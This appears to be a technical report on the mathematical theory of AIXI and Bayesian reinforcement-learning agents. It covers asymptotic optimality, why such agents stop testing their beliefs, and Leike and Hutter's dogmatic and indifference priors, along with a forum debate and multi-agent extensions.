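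The proof fails for a stochastic sequence because it needs the positive floor $\alpha$ on the probability of the history so far. Each random bit lowers that probability, even if the agent predicts as well as possible, so no such floor exists. Hutter expected that bounds like those for pure prediction might hold for AIXI in passive environments generally, but thought they would be difficult to prove.

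Another original calculation shows that such bounds cannot hold for every universal prior. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Always predicting 1 is the best strategy, and it is wrong 40% of the time. The agent gives this true environment a weight of 0.1 and gives 0.9 to a rival environment that rewards a prediction of 0 with probability 0.4 and a prediction of 1 with probability 0.3.

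Both environments reward a 0 with probability 0.4. The agent assigns a 1 a reward probability of $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.33$, so it outputs 0. Since a 0 is equally likely to be rewarded in both environments, the result leaves the weights unchanged. The agent therefore outputs 0 forever and is wrong 60% of the time. Spreading a small enough weight over the rest of the universal class makes the prior universal, and the agent still gets stuck with probability close to 1.

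A Solomonoff predictor would not get stuck, because it knows that the two bits are alternatives. After seeing about 60% ones, it predicts 1.

### Convergence on outputs the agent never gives

In the last example, the agent perfectly forecasts the result of its own outputs but never corrects its forecast for the output it doesn't choose. Hutter warned of this gap in 2000, when he proved that AIXI's mixture converges to the true environment on the actions and percepts that actually occur.

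He explains the problem for a horizon of 1, with rewards of 0 or 1, and gives a condition that would solve it. Let $h$ be the history, $y$ the output that the agent gives and $r$ the reward that follows. The condition is that, for some constant $C$,

$$|\mu(r' \mid h y') - \xi(r' \mid h y')| < C\,|\mu(r \mid h y) - \xi(r \mid h y)|$$

for every possible output $y'$ and reward $r'$, at least on average. In words, the mixture's error about any alternative must be no more than a fixed multiple of its error about the output the agent gave. Hutter calls environments with this property uniform. As the error about the actual outputs goes to 0, the error about all the others must follow.

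For example, if $C$ is 5 and the mixture is off by 0.001 for the output the agent gives, it is off by less than 0.005 for every other output. If the agent then passes over a better output, that output's chance of reward is less than 0.006 higher. Hutter states that in uniform environments, with a bounded horizon, the share of wrong decisions, each weighted by the value it loses, goes to 0. He adds that some relevant environments are not uniform.

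The noisy sequence violates the condition. The agent's error about a 0 is exactly 0 and its error about a 1 stays at 0.27, so no constant multiple of the first error is as large as the second.

Pure prediction has the same gap but still has good error bounds, which Hutter found somewhat reassuring in 2000. However, a Solomonoff predictor receives the true bit whatever it predicts, while AIXI receives only the reward for the output it gave.

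The theorem for deterministic sequences does not need the condition. A correct output earns the highest possible reward, so the agent loses nothing by knowing little about the other output. A wrong output earns 0, which is evidence against the environments that made it look best. In the noisy sequence, the agent expects a reward 40% of the time and gets it, so it has no reason to reconsider.

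## Why Bayesian agents stop testing their beliefs

The agent that gets stuck on the noisy sequence looks only one step ahead, so it ignores what it could learn from a test. AIXI values information when it has a longer horizon. Hutter conjectured in his 2005 book that AIXI would come to act optimally, on average, in every computable environment, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. His proof covers Bayesian agents with any fixed prior.

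### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

At each step $t$, let the gap be the difference between the value of the best policy from the current history and the value of the agent's own policy from there:

$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$$

Here $\mu$ is the true environment and $h_t$ is the history that the agent's own actions have produced. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for a policy in a class of environments.

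- A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to 0 in every environment in the class.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the average of the gap over the first $n$ steps goes to 0 as $n$ grows.

For example, suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ acts perfectly except that it forgoes one reward of 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The gap is at least 0.5 at each of those steps, so the agent is not strongly optimal. But each lapse adds at most 1 to the sum of all the gaps, and only 11 lapses occur in the first 1,024 steps. The average gap is therefore about 0.01 by then and keeps falling, so the agent is weakly optimal.

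Both standards compare the agent's performance with the best still possible from its current situation. An agent that has fallen into hell can do no better than 0, so its gap is 0 and it counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as unavoidable for learners in environments with traps. An agent that wrongly fears hell and never tests that belief has a positive gap forever, so it fails both standards.

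### When one more test is not worth its cost

An original example shows why a discounting Bayesian agent stops testing its beliefs. At each step, the agent can take a reward of 0.5 or press a button. Pressing the button gives a reward of 0 until it unlocks and 1 from then on, and the agent can only find out whether it has unlocked by pressing it. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the button never unlocking and $\frac{1}{2k(k+1)}$ to its unlocking at step $k$.

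After a failed press at step $s$, the odds that the button will ever unlock are 1 to $s+1$. Pressing again can gain at most 0.5 of value if it does unlock, and loses at least $0.5(1-\gamma)$ if it never does. The agent therefore has no reason to press again once

$$\frac{1}{s+1} \le 1-\gamma$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent never presses the button again if a press fails at step 10 or later. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same holds from step 100. If the button unlocks after the agent has stopped pressing, the agent takes 0.5 forever when it could have had 1.

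A planning horizon that grows with age solves this problem. Under quadratic discounting, a single step at age $t$ carries $1/(t+1)$ of the remaining weight, so the weighted loss from a press shrinks about as fast as the agent's estimated chance of success. After a failed press, the agent always gains by trying again at about three times that age, so it never stops for good. Such an agent will stop only if later tests require it to give up more reward.

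### Orseau's proof

Orseau's result also holds for agents with growing horizons. In the proof Leike gives, the agent has two actions. "Exploit" yields a reward of 0.5, and "explore" leads through a corridor of zero rewards back to the start. The later the agent enters the corridor, the longer it is. If the agent enters at step $t$, the corridor covers all but $1/t$ of the agent's remaining discount weight.

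1. Suppose the agent explores infinitely often in this environment, $\mu$. Each time it enters the corridor, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$, so at those moments the value goes to 0.
2. A Bayesian agent learns the value of its own policy. Its estimate at those moments must therefore also go to 0.
3. The environment is deterministic and gives every percept that occurs a probability of 1, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w(\mu)$. Exploiting forever is worth 0.5 in $\mu$. The agent therefore always has a policy available that it values at $w(\mu)/2$ or more, and the policy it chooses must look at least as good.
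4. An estimate cannot go to 0 and also stay above $w(\mu)/2$. The agent must therefore stop exploring after some step $t_0$.
5. A second computable environment behaves exactly like $\mu$ up to $t_0$, but from then on exploring leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent receives the same percepts in both environments, so it never explores again. It earns 0.5 at every step, and the gap stays at 0.5.

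A constant gap rules out both strong and weak optimality. The proof does not determine when the agent stops testing its beliefs. If $w(\mu)$ is $2^{-10}$, for instance, $1/t$ falls below $w(\mu)/2$ only after step 2,048, and the agent's forecasts may need much longer to become accurate enough.

Rothschild's seller may settle on the wrong price through bad luck, but here, for every prior that covers the computable environments, there is an environment in which the agent is certain to fail. This happens even though no one threatens the agent. Orseau called it the "good enough effect", because the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that exploring more isn't worth the reward it expects to give up. A threat of punishment increases the expected loss from exploring.

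It is less clear whether this is a defect in the agent. Orseau's later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), describes the behaviour as sometimes suboptimal but "still the most rational one". Asymptotic optimality requires success in every environment of the class, however improbable the agent thinks it is. A Bayesian agent gives up success in an improbable environment if securing it would mean losing too much reward in the others. In Orseau's first environment, an agent that kept exploring would lose nearly all its remaining value every time it entered the corridor.

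### What other policies can achieve

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any policy, Bayesian or not, could meet the two standards in the class of all deterministic computable environments. All three parts of their Theorem 8 are negative, but a separate theorem gives a positive result for geometric discounting.

| Discount function | Strongly optimal policy | Weakly optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any computable one | none | none that a program can compute |
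| Geometric | none | exists, but is incomputable |
| Quadratic, $1/(k(k+1))$ | none | none, computable or not |

*No policy is strongly optimal under any computable discount.* Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that plays down three times in a row has a value of at most 0.37 at the start of that run. In this environment, a strongly optimal policy's value must approach 0.5, so after some step $T$ it never plays down three times in a row.

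Suppose the environment is changed so that three downs in a row after $T$ unlock a reward of 1 for each down, starting with the third. The policy never discovers the change and keeps a value of at most 0.5, although playing down from then on would be worth 0.81. For other discount functions, Lattimore and Hutter replace the three steps with a stretch that holds about a quarter of the agent's remaining discount weight. As in Orseau's proof, the argument works because a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making tests of that length, and the environment can change afterwards.

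No computable policy is weakly optimal. If a program can compute the policy, an environment can run that program to predict the policy's next action, then give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The policy then gets no reward, and the gap between its value and the optimal value is 1 at every step. This argument doesn't apply to an incomputable policy, because the environment built against it would also be incomputable and so outside the class.

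Lattimore and Hutter doubt that the world is generally this hostile, because the environment has to be about as complex as the policy it defeats. But they see a difficulty if the environment is also a learning agent, because each side could keep growing more complex to outdo the other.

*Weak optimality under geometric discounting.* Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that takes a list of environments and mostly does what is best in the first one that fits the history so far. At step $t$ it starts a burst of random actions with probability $1/t$, and the burst lasts about $\ln t$ steps.

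Under geometric discounting, a test only needs to last a fixed number of steps, since later rewards hardly affect the value. The bursts of random actions eventually exceed any fixed length, and there are infinitely many of them. If the model is wrong in a way that keeps lowering the agent's value, some burst will by chance contain the sequence of actions that exposes the error. The bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million steps, so they hardly affect the average.

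### Tests as long as the agent's past

The same method fails under quadratic discounting. At age $t$, half of the agent's remaining discount weight lies more than $t$ steps ahead. To rule out a large reward beyond that point, an agent aged 1,000 may need to run a test for 1,000 steps, and would then have spent half its life so far on that test.

Lattimore and Hutter turn this into a proof. Up pays 0.5 again, but down now pays 0.25. Suppose that, for infinitely many $t$, a policy plays down from step $t$ to step $2t$. During the first half of each such stretch, the gap is at least 1/16. Those steps make up a quarter of all steps up to $2t$, so the average gap is at least 1/64 at the end of each stretch and cannot go to 0. A weakly optimal policy must therefore stop making such tests after some step $T$.

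In a second environment, an unbroken run of downs from some step $t$ after $T$ to step $2t$ unlocks a reward of 1. The policy never makes that run, so its value stays at or below 0.5. Starting the run at any later point would be worth at least 0.625.

Lattimore extended the result in his 2013 thesis, proving that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all computable environments unless the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

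Leike stresses that the impossibility results for strong optimality and for long horizons apply only to deterministic policies. A random policy can avoid the strong optimality result because its value is an average over its random choices. Suppose it plays "down" with probability $1/\ln t$ at each step $t$ from step 3 on. Its expected loss goes to 0, but with probability 1 it plays "down" three times in a row infinitely often, so it would discover the reward in the changed environment.

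This works because three steps are always enough. If the required run grew in proportion to the agent's age, it would soon become too unlikely to happen by chance. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) that their randomised agent Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. They tentatively suspect that no agent can do this with an unbounded horizon.

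Even then, an agent can meet a more lenient standard. Leike proves that under Thompson sampling the expected gap goes to 0 for every discount function. This standard allows infinitely many long tests that sacrifice reward, as long as the probability of being in the middle of one goes to 0.

### Where every mistake can be undone

In ergodic Markov decision processes, a growing horizon is enough to make a Bayesian agent optimal without forcing it to explore. Only the current state and action affect what comes next in these environments, and the agent can always return to states it has left, so no punishment is permanent.

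In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent's value approaches the best possible in every ergodic Markov decision process if its discount weights have a finite sum and the ratio of successive weights, $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$, approaches 1. For quadratic weights the ratio is $k/(k+2)$, which is 0.83 at step 10 and 0.998 at step 1,000. For geometric weights the ratio stays at $\gamma$, so geometric discounting does not meet the second condition.

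The proof compares the Bayesian agent with a policy that ignores everything it has learned, explores the whole environment from scratch and then does what is best. Call this policy $\pi_t$ if it starts at step $t$. For any history $h$ that ends before step $t$, and with all values taken from $h$ on,

$$w(\mu \mid h)\left(V^*_\mu - V^{\text{Bayes}}_\mu\right) \le \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\left(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi_t}_\nu\right)$$

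The right-hand side is the shortfall of $\pi_t$, averaged over the environments the agent considers possible. The Bayesian agent maximises the average value, so its own average shortfall cannot be larger. The true environment contributes only part of that average, and no part is negative, so its contribution cannot exceed the right-hand side. With probability 1, the posterior weight of the true environment does not go to 0. So if the shortfall of $\pi_t$ goes to 0 in every environment, the Bayesian agent's shortfall in the true environment must too.

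In a finite ergodic process, an agent can explore everything to a given level of confidence in a fixed number of steps, say 1,000. Under quadratic discounting, the next 1,000 steps carry half the agent's remaining discount weight at age 1,000, 1% at age 99,000 and 0.1% at age 999,000. If the true environment has a posterior weight of 0.1, the Bayesian agent's gap is at most about 0.1 at age 99,000 and 0.01 at age 999,000. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, the next 1,000 steps carry more than 99.99% of the remaining discount weight at every age, so the potential loss from exploring again never becomes small.

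The comparison shows only that if the agent were still far from optimal, it would judge a full round of testing to be better than what it was doing. The agent does not have to explore from scratch.

The earlier result about lasting gains and temporary punishments is one case of this. As the agent's horizon grows, it eventually tests the threat unless it is certain the threat is real. Leike notes that a bounded horizon can leave a Bayesian agent permanently stuck even in an ergodic process.

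An agent may also have a short horizon because it lacks the computing power to plan further ahead. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) studies agents that plan over a much shorter horizon than their designer wants. Such an agent ignores any benefits of a test that arrive after its horizon, however much the designer cares about them.

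Ergodicity is stricter than some later results require. Leike uses a weaker condition called recoverability. Suppose one agent follows the worst policy until step $t$ and then switches to the best, while another follows the best policy all along. Recoverability requires the first agent's loss relative to the second to approach zero as $t$ grows. A growing horizon makes this easier to satisfy because the agent has more time to recover. If the horizon stays fixed, the environment must allow faster and faster recovery.

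### A horizon that grows, but slowly

In ergodic processes, the horizon must grow without limit so that the agent can make up the reward lost in any test. In the class of all computable environments, it must grow more slowly than the agent's age, or an agent with a deterministic policy has no time for the tests it needs. Leike gives a discount function that meets both conditions, with weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$. The table lists its approximate effective horizon at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ beside those of the other two schemes.

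| Scheme | Age 100 | Age 10,000 | Age 1,000,000 | Bayes-optimal agent becomes optimal in ergodic processes | Some deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all computable environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 69 | 69 | 69 | not in general | yes |
| $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ | 15 | 140 | 1,387 | yes | yes |
| Quadratic | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | yes | no |

At age 1,000,000 under the middle scheme, a test that lasts one such horizon is about 0.14% as long as the agent's past. Under quadratic discounting, the test is as long as the agent's past.

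The last column shows only that a suitable policy exists. A Bayes-optimal agent with the middle discount function still stops testing in Orseau's environment, because the corridor there gets longer as the agent's horizon grows. To become weakly optimal, the agent would have to run some tests that it expects to reduce its reward.

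## The dogmatic prior: a universal agent held by fear of hell

The Bayesian agents in Orseau's proof run some tests before they stop. Leike and Hutter proved that a badly chosen universal prior can keep AIXI from running even one. For any computable policy, however foolish, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects even a little reward from doing so. They called this prior dogmatic because the agent follows the policy as if it were an ideology.

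### An ordinary world with a tripwire

Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, a computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, and define an environment $\nu$ by two rules.

- As long as the agent has always acted as $\pi$ would, $\nu$ gives every percept the same probability as $\xi$ does.
- From the first departure on, $\nu$ gives an empty observation and a reward of 0 at every step, including the step of the departure itself.

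A program can approximate the probabilities of $\nu$ from below, because it can do so for $\xi$ and can run $\pi$ to check whether the agent has obeyed. So $\nu$ belongs to AIXI's class of environments. This step of the proof requires $\pi$ to be computable.

The dogmatic prior then mixes the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This mixture is still universal, because every environment keeps at least a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the weight it had under $\xi$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an environment that had a weight of one in a thousand now has at least one in 200,000. (The weights of $\nu$ and $\xi$ add up to only 0.505. A universal prior may sum to less than 1, and updating rescales the weights anyway.)

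### The proof with ε = 0.01

The theorem is that the next action of $\pi$ is the only optimal action under $\xi'$ at any history $h$ where the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and the value of $\pi$ under the ordinary mixture, $V^\pi_\xi(h)$, is greater than $\varepsilon$.

1. Both $\nu$ and $\xi$ give $h$ the same probability. The posterior weight of $\nu$ is therefore $\frac{1/2}{1/2+\varepsilon/2} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$, or 0.990, and $\xi$ has the remaining 0.0099. These weights are the same after one step of obedience and after a billion.
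2. If the agent departs from $\pi$, it gets 0 in $\nu$. In $\xi$ it can get at most 1. A departure is therefore worth at most 0.0099.
3. If the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same rewards, so obeying is worth $V^\pi_\xi(h)$, which is more than 0.01 by assumption.

The margin is as thin as 0.0099 against 0.01 only in the extreme case where obedience earns almost no reward and the ordinary mixture assigns probability 1 to perfect reward after a departure. Suppose instead that, under $\xi$, obedience has value 0.3 and the best departure has value 0.9. An agent with the ordinary prior would depart, but the dogmatic agent compares 0.3 with $0.0099 \times 0.9$, or about 0.009, and keeps obeying.

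### Why evidence never corrects the belief

While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to every percept it receives, so no percept is evidence for or against the threat.

The agent still learns a great deal, because $\nu$ copies a universal mixture and its forecasts improve with experience in the same way. An agent with the dogmatic prior predicts exactly the same results of obeying as an agent with the ordinary prior would in its place, so checking only those predictions would reveal nothing wrong. The dogmatic agent never disobeys, and the two agents disagree only about what would happen if it did.

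Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to simple tasks. In sequence prediction, a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong earns an average reward of 1/3. AIXI with a prior dogmatic about this policy will follow it and do worse than an agent that guesses at random and earns 1/2. They make an exception for an agent with a constant horizon of 1. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a nonzero expected reward, and in a Markov decision process it can keep AIXI in any loop that gives some reward.

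### When the agent breaks out

The dogmatic agent can prefer to leave only when obeying is worth almost nothing. If the ordinary mixture values the best departure at $u$, the dogmatic agent values it at $0.0099u$, so obeying must be worth no more than that. With $u = 0.6$, the limit is about 0.006.

Even then the agent may follow $\pi$ a little longer. Suppose $\pi$ will bring a reward of 0.5 on each of the next five steps and nothing afterwards. An agent with $\gamma = 0.999$ values this at only 0.0025, but it collects the five rewards first, because it can still stop following $\pi$ when they run out.

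Whether the agent keeps following $\pi$ depends on its own estimate of $\pi$'s value. This estimate approaches the true value, because a Bayesian agent learns the value of the policy it follows. So if the true value stays well above $\varepsilon$, the agent will in the long run have no reason to leave $\pi$.

An original calculation connects this with the deterrence threshold. Let obedience be worth $v$, and let a departure be worth $u$ if the threat is false and 0 if it is true. The agent complies when $v \ge (1-w)u$, so

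$$w^* = 1 - \frac{v}{u}$$

With $v = 0.5$ and $u = 0.75$, the threshold is 1/3. The threshold was $1/(3\gamma)$ for the same lasting gain when hell started one step later. The factor $\gamma$ disappears because the agent no longer gets one step of higher reward before the punishment begins.

If obedience is worth half as much as a safe departure, a belief of 0.5 in the threat is enough to keep the agent obedient. If it is worth a hundredth as much, the agent needs a belief of 0.99. The theorem uses such an extreme belief so that the agent will follow even policies that yield almost no reward.

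### Where the discount function enters

In the proof of the theorem, the discount function matters only through the value of obeying. It can still decide whether the agent breaks out. Suppose $\pi$ brings a reward of 1 at every tenth step and 0 otherwise, and the agent has learned this pattern. Just after a reward, the next one is ten steps away, counting the current step, and obedience is worth

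$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^9}{1-\gamma^{10}}$$

This is 0.096 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.059 at $\gamma = 0.9$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ both agents stay. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it is 0.001, so the agent leaves just after a reward if the expected value of leaving under the ordinary mixture exceeds about 0.1. This agent assigns hell as much probability as the others do, but it discounts a reward ten steps away so heavily that it has almost nothing to lose.

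The discount function also determines how long the agent must obey to earn about as much as $\pi$. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable $\pi$ and any $\varepsilon$, some universal prior gives AIXI a starting value within $\varepsilon$ of the value of $\pi$ in every environment, even an incomputable one. By Lattimore's lemma, obeying for one effective horizon is enough, because what the agent does later barely affects this value. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the horizon is 44 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$.

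It has to obey during those steps whatever happens, even if every reward is 0. The proof therefore applies the theorem with a second, smaller number $\varepsilon'$. There are finitely many histories of up to $k$ steps, and $\pi$ has a positive value under $\xi$ after each of them, so some positive $\varepsilon'$ is smaller than all these values.

This report's own rough estimate shows how small $\varepsilon'$ may have to be. If there are only two possible percepts, it takes about $k$ bits to specify an environment that replays a given $k$-step history and then gives reward 1 forever. The ordinary mixture includes this environment, so it assigns $\pi$ a value of at least about $2^{-k}$ after that history. An $\varepsilon'$ of about $2^{-44}$ is then small enough at $\gamma = 0.9$, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it has to be about $2^{-459}$. So a patient agent may need a far more extreme prior than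 an impatient one to keep following $\pi$ for long without reward.

### Finite lifetimes and the indifference prior

If the agent cares about only its first $m$ steps, a dogmatic prior can determine its action at every one of them. Leike and Hutter show that for any policy, some universal prior makes every action of that policy uniquely optimal until step $m$. The policy need not be computable, because a table can list what it does in the finitely many histories up to step $m$.

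For such agents they also construct an indifference prior, under which every policy is optimal. It comes from a modified universal machine whose programs all begin with $m$ extra bits. If the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, the machine flips the action at each step whose extra bit is 1 before passing it to the rest of the program.

With $m = 2$, the extra bits can be 00, 01, 10 or 11, all with equal weight. If the agent plays 01, the four versions of the program turn this into 01, 00, 11 and 10. If it plays 11, they turn it into 11, 10, 01 and 00. In both cases the rest of the program receives each of the four sequences exactly once, so the percepts have the same probabilities whatever the agent does. The agent sees no connection between its actions and its rewards, and no experience within its $m$ steps can change this, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

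Both priors disable the agent, the dogmatic prior by making it think that one wrong action will ruin everything, and the indifference prior by making it think that nothing it does makes a difference. A single indifference prior works for all policies, whereas each policy needs its own dogmatic prior.

The indifference prior depends on the agent's lifespan. Every program on the modified machine is longer than $m$ bits, and the result no longer holds if the agent lives longer while the machine stays the same. Leike and Hutter note that Solomonoff prediction has a similar weakness. Its error bound guarantees little over $m$ steps if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than $m$ bits.

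### What happens to the measure of intelligence

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average value across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. If the measure uses AIXI's own prior, AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. Genewein and colleagues still describe AIXI's optimality on average as the basis of this score.

Once the two priors differ, AIXI can score almost as low as possible. Leike and Hutter show that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to any achievable score, because a program can store another policy's actions for the first $k$ steps. Some computable policy therefore scores close to the minimum. Under a prior dogmatic about that policy, AIXI follows it and gets nearly the same score.

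Some choices of universal prior also make a given AIXI score badly on this measure. Suppose a new environment sends the agent to hell if its first action is the one this AIXI takes, and to heaven otherwise. A universal prior can give this environment a weight of 0.99. This AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some universal prior gives it a score within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

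Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If another policy does better than $\pi$ in some environment, the two must act differently at some history. The class contains a "buddy environment" that leads to that history, then gives reward 1 forever for the action of $\pi$ and 0 forever for any other action, so the other policy does worse there. A universal class therefore contains heavens and hells that favor any given policy, and only the prior determines how much weight each one gets.

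### Are such priors unnatural?

The obvious objection is that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior by accident. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) explains why theorists can ignore the choice of universal machine when they study pure prediction. The universal distributions of any two machines stay within constant factors of each other, so theorists call the choice largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every machine. But the dogmatic mixture is also within constant factors of the ordinary one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it gives every sequence of percepts at least 0.005 times the ordinary probability, whatever the agent's actions. A predictor can overcome such factors with data, but they are enough to stop an agent from collecting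 the data.

Genewein and colleagues say that the universal prior is not arbitrary, because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. This supports giving programs exponentially less weight as their length increases, but it doesn't determine which machine should be used to measure that length.

One proposal is to accept only machines close to a trusted reference machine. A compiler is a prefix that lets one machine run the programs of another, and its length measures how far apart the two are. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for their constructions, where $K$ is complexity on the reference machine $U$ and $c$ is a constant.

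| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on the reference machine | Bits to run the reference machine on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $K(U)+K(m)+c$ | $m$ |
| Dogmatic | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)+c$ | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |

A limit on compiler length would exclude the indifference prior for an agent with a long life, since a life of 1,000 steps needs a 1,000-bit compiler. It would also exclude dogma about very complicated policies. Simple dogmas are much harder to exclude, as the last column shows when worked out for particular values of $\varepsilon$:

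| Obedience holds while its value exceeds | Posterior weight of hell | Most that a departure can be worth | Bits to run the reference machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10 |

If a policy always looks worth more than 0.25, a two-bit bias is enough to keep the agent following it. A policy such as "do nothing" adds very little to the length. The constant $c$ could be large, but it is the same for every policy.

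Leike and Hutter's more basic objection to the proposal is that somebody still has to choose the reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid any such choice. He imagined moving at random between universal machines, with shorter compilers making a move more likely, and looked for a distribution over machines that these moves would leave unchanged. It would have given each machine a natural weight, but he found that no such distribution exists.

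### The forum debate

Stuart Armstrong started an online debate about the theorem in 2015 with a simplified example. Outputting "0" earns a small reward $\varepsilon$ in both of two environments, Heaven and Hell. Any other output earns a high reward in Heaven but permanently ends all reward in Hell. If the choice of programming language makes Hell more than $1/\varepsilon$ times as likely as Heaven, AIXI outputs "0" forever, whatever its discount rate.

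One participant objected that a real AIXI would soon discover that it was not in this Hell, because the real world would not give it a reward of $\varepsilon$ for every "0". This is a fair criticism of the example, but it does not apply to the theorem, where $\nu$ copies the ordinary mixture's predictions. The same participant gave a version corrected in a similar way, in which the agent keeps outputting "I am stupid". They added that punishing the agent for this might not make it stop. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, an occasional reward from a hardware fault could keep obedience worthwhile.

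A stronger objection is that a single unpunished departure would completely refute the threat, because $\nu$ gives probability 0 to anything but an empty observation and zero reward after a departure. Another participant therefore suggested that operators override the agent's choices during an early learning phase and make it try other outputs.

The reply was that the operators could not know when they had forced enough tests. A prior might, for instance, favour a world like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the Sun, and no training phase could safely test that. Similarly, if the prior favours a world where departures are harmless for the first million steps and lead to hell afterwards, a shorter learning phase produces no evidence against it.

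Some participants saw no mistake in the agent's behaviour. They argued that an agent that is 99% sure of hell *should* keep outputting "0", and that any intelligent being has to start from some prior, so the fault lies with whoever chose the prior. Defenders of the result accepted this, but pointed out that many people had hoped a preference for simplicity would determine which prior to use.

Others compared the problem to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome dominates a decision, and asked whether AIXI could ignore very small probabilities. Ignoring them would not help, because the dogmatic prior makes hell very likely. The rewards are also bounded, so the deterrent does not depend on an enormous penalty.

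The most practical suggestion was to pick an existing language such as C++ without adding anything odd. Several participants expected this to work, though none had a proof. The deterrence thresholds suggest that it would work better for lasting gains than for one-off gains. Even if hell had a probability of only one in a million in such a language, a sufficiently patient agent would give up a one-off gain for fear of it, but would still take any substantial lasting gain.

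Choosing a language innocently also gives no protection against an environment designed to exploit it, because for every language there is an environment that defeats the AIXI using it. One participant replied that the laws of physics are not chosen by an adversary, and another answered that those laws may still allow adversaries to exist.

### Dogmatic beliefs among several agents

Later research still treats the theorem as a limit on Bayesian agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) extends it to groups of learning agents.

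They prove that for any environment with several agents, and any deterministic policies those agents might follow, some set of beliefs makes the policies a subjective equilibrium. Each agent believes that deviating would bring a disastrous reward, so following its policy is optimal given its beliefs. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, actual play never contradicts those beliefs.

The economists Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that in a repeated game, every subjective equilibrium leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues explain that this no longer holds when agents are also uncertain about the rewards and see only part of what happens. They show that suitable beliefs exist for any set of policies, but not that agents are likely to start with them.

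Meulemans and colleagues also study embedded agents, which see themselves as part of the universe they predict and so have beliefs about their own actions. An ordinary dogmatic agent believes that departing from a particular policy would *cause* a disaster, whereas an embedded agent can take its own departure as *evidence* that it lives in a universe with low rewards. It then avoids departing even though the act itself does no harm, as someone might avoid a medical test for fear of the result. Meulemans and colleagues warn that this could make dogmatic beliefs a worse problem for embedded agents, and they call safe exploration that overcomes such beliefs a critical open challenge.

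## Why a one-step agent escapes, and when it does not

A dogmatic prior keeps an agent obedient only while the agent expects more reward from obeying than from disobeying. A one-step agent counts only the reward at the current step, so Leike and Hutter make an exception for AIXI with a constant horizon of 1, which they call "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". They give no calculation for this, so the calculations below for their example are original to this report.

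### Right on every third bit

In the example, AIXI predicts a deterministic sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct guess. The policy $\pi$ guesses correctly only at every third step (3, 6, 9, ...). The prior is dogmatic about $\pi$ with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so while the agent follows $\pi$, hell has a posterior weight of 0.990 and the ordinary mixture has 0.0099.

At first a one-step agent may expect some reward from every guess of $\pi$, and it obeys. As it learns the pattern, the reward it expects from obeying at steps such as 100 and 101 falls towards 0. If the ordinary mixture gives the opposite guess a 50% chance of being right, departing is worth $0.0099 \times 0.5$, or about 0.005. The agent departs at the first step where it expects less than that from obeying.

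The value of departing can't also shrink to 0 while the agent waits, because the opposite guess is right at these steps in the true environment. That environment is deterministic, so it keeps at least its starting weight in the mixture.

When the agent departs, it earns a reward of 1, which permanently refutes the threat. Even without that reward, the threat would have stopped affecting the agent's choices after it departed, because every further action in hell earns 0. Believing it was in hell would give the agent no reason to prefer one action over another, so it would choose by the ordinary mixture alone.

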